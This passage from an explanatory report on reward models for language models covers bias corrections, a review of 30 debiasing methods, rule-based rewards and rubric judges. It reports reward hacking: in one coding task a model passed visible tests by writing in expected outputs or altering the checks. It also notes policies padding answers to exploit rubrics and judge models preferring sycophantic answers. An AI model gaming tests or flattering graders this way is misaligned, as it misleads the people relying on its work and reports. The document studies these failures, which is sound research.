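|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four cases, so every measurement on the test answers gives the same result. Adding more features to the test wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

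The one partial exception is a test whose answers come from the starting policy. Developers can then estimate the effect by giving more weight to answers that training would make more common. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives, and the worst exploitation tends to occur in those cases.

To distinguish the four outcomes, developers need to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare their answers on quality and on features the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-n or a short training run would be enough. The comparison covers only the features developers chose to measure, and it is reliable only if the measure of quality doesn't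 share the reward's errors.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none provided this evidence. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported better answers from the resulting policies but didn't track enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

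The 30 methods may still be useful, because the standard for success is strict. It requires that no other unwanted feature change at all, even for the better. A developer might reasonably accept a correction that makes answers much better and slightly more confident. But the review means that a published claim to have removed a bias usually establishes only that the bias is gone from a particular test.

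### Replacing the learned reward with rules or rubrics

When a program can check the answer, a rule-based reward avoids the errors of both raters and reward models. It also makes the cause of a failure easier to find, because anyone can read the rule.

Language models can exploit whatever a rule-based reward leaves out. In Beigi and colleagues' coding task, the model could see the tests and pass them by writing in the expected outputs or altering the checks instead of solving the problem. Hidden tests would prevent this if they covered enough cases, which the two easiest tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment did not. Developers may also need to reward qualities that the rule ignores, as DeepSeek did by adding a reward for keeping to one language.

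Many requests have no single right answer. For these requests, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks each answer against. For the Kazakhstan question, a rubric might give two points for naming Astana as the capital, subtract two for naming Almaty, and subtract one for expressing too much certainty. "The capital is Almaty" would then score badly even if most raters liked it, because the criteria are written down rather than inferred from raters' choices.

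A rubric can still contain mistakes, and the model that applies it can misread an answer or be biased. The chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges, for example, usually preferred sycophantic answers. Detailed criteria leave less to the judge's discretion but give the policy more specific targets to exploit. If a rubric for medical advice gives a point for each risk mentioned, a policy can score higher by listing every possible risk, and the patient may miss the one that matters. A criterion against irrelevant warnings would help, but the judge would then have to decide which warnings were relevant.

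Rubrics also don't guarantee a better match with human judgement. Lv and colleagues' model learned to write criteria, but these matched the experts' choices less often than the experts agreed with one another.

Lamparth and colleagues' analysis also applies to rubrics and rule-based checks, because it assumes only that the reward is a number. Suppose a developer notices padding and adds a word limit to the medical rubric. The policy could respond by cutting the repetition or the explanation of when to see a doctor. To find out which, the developer would have to train a policy with the new rubric and read its answers, because scoring a fixed set of old answers wouldn't show how the policy changes.
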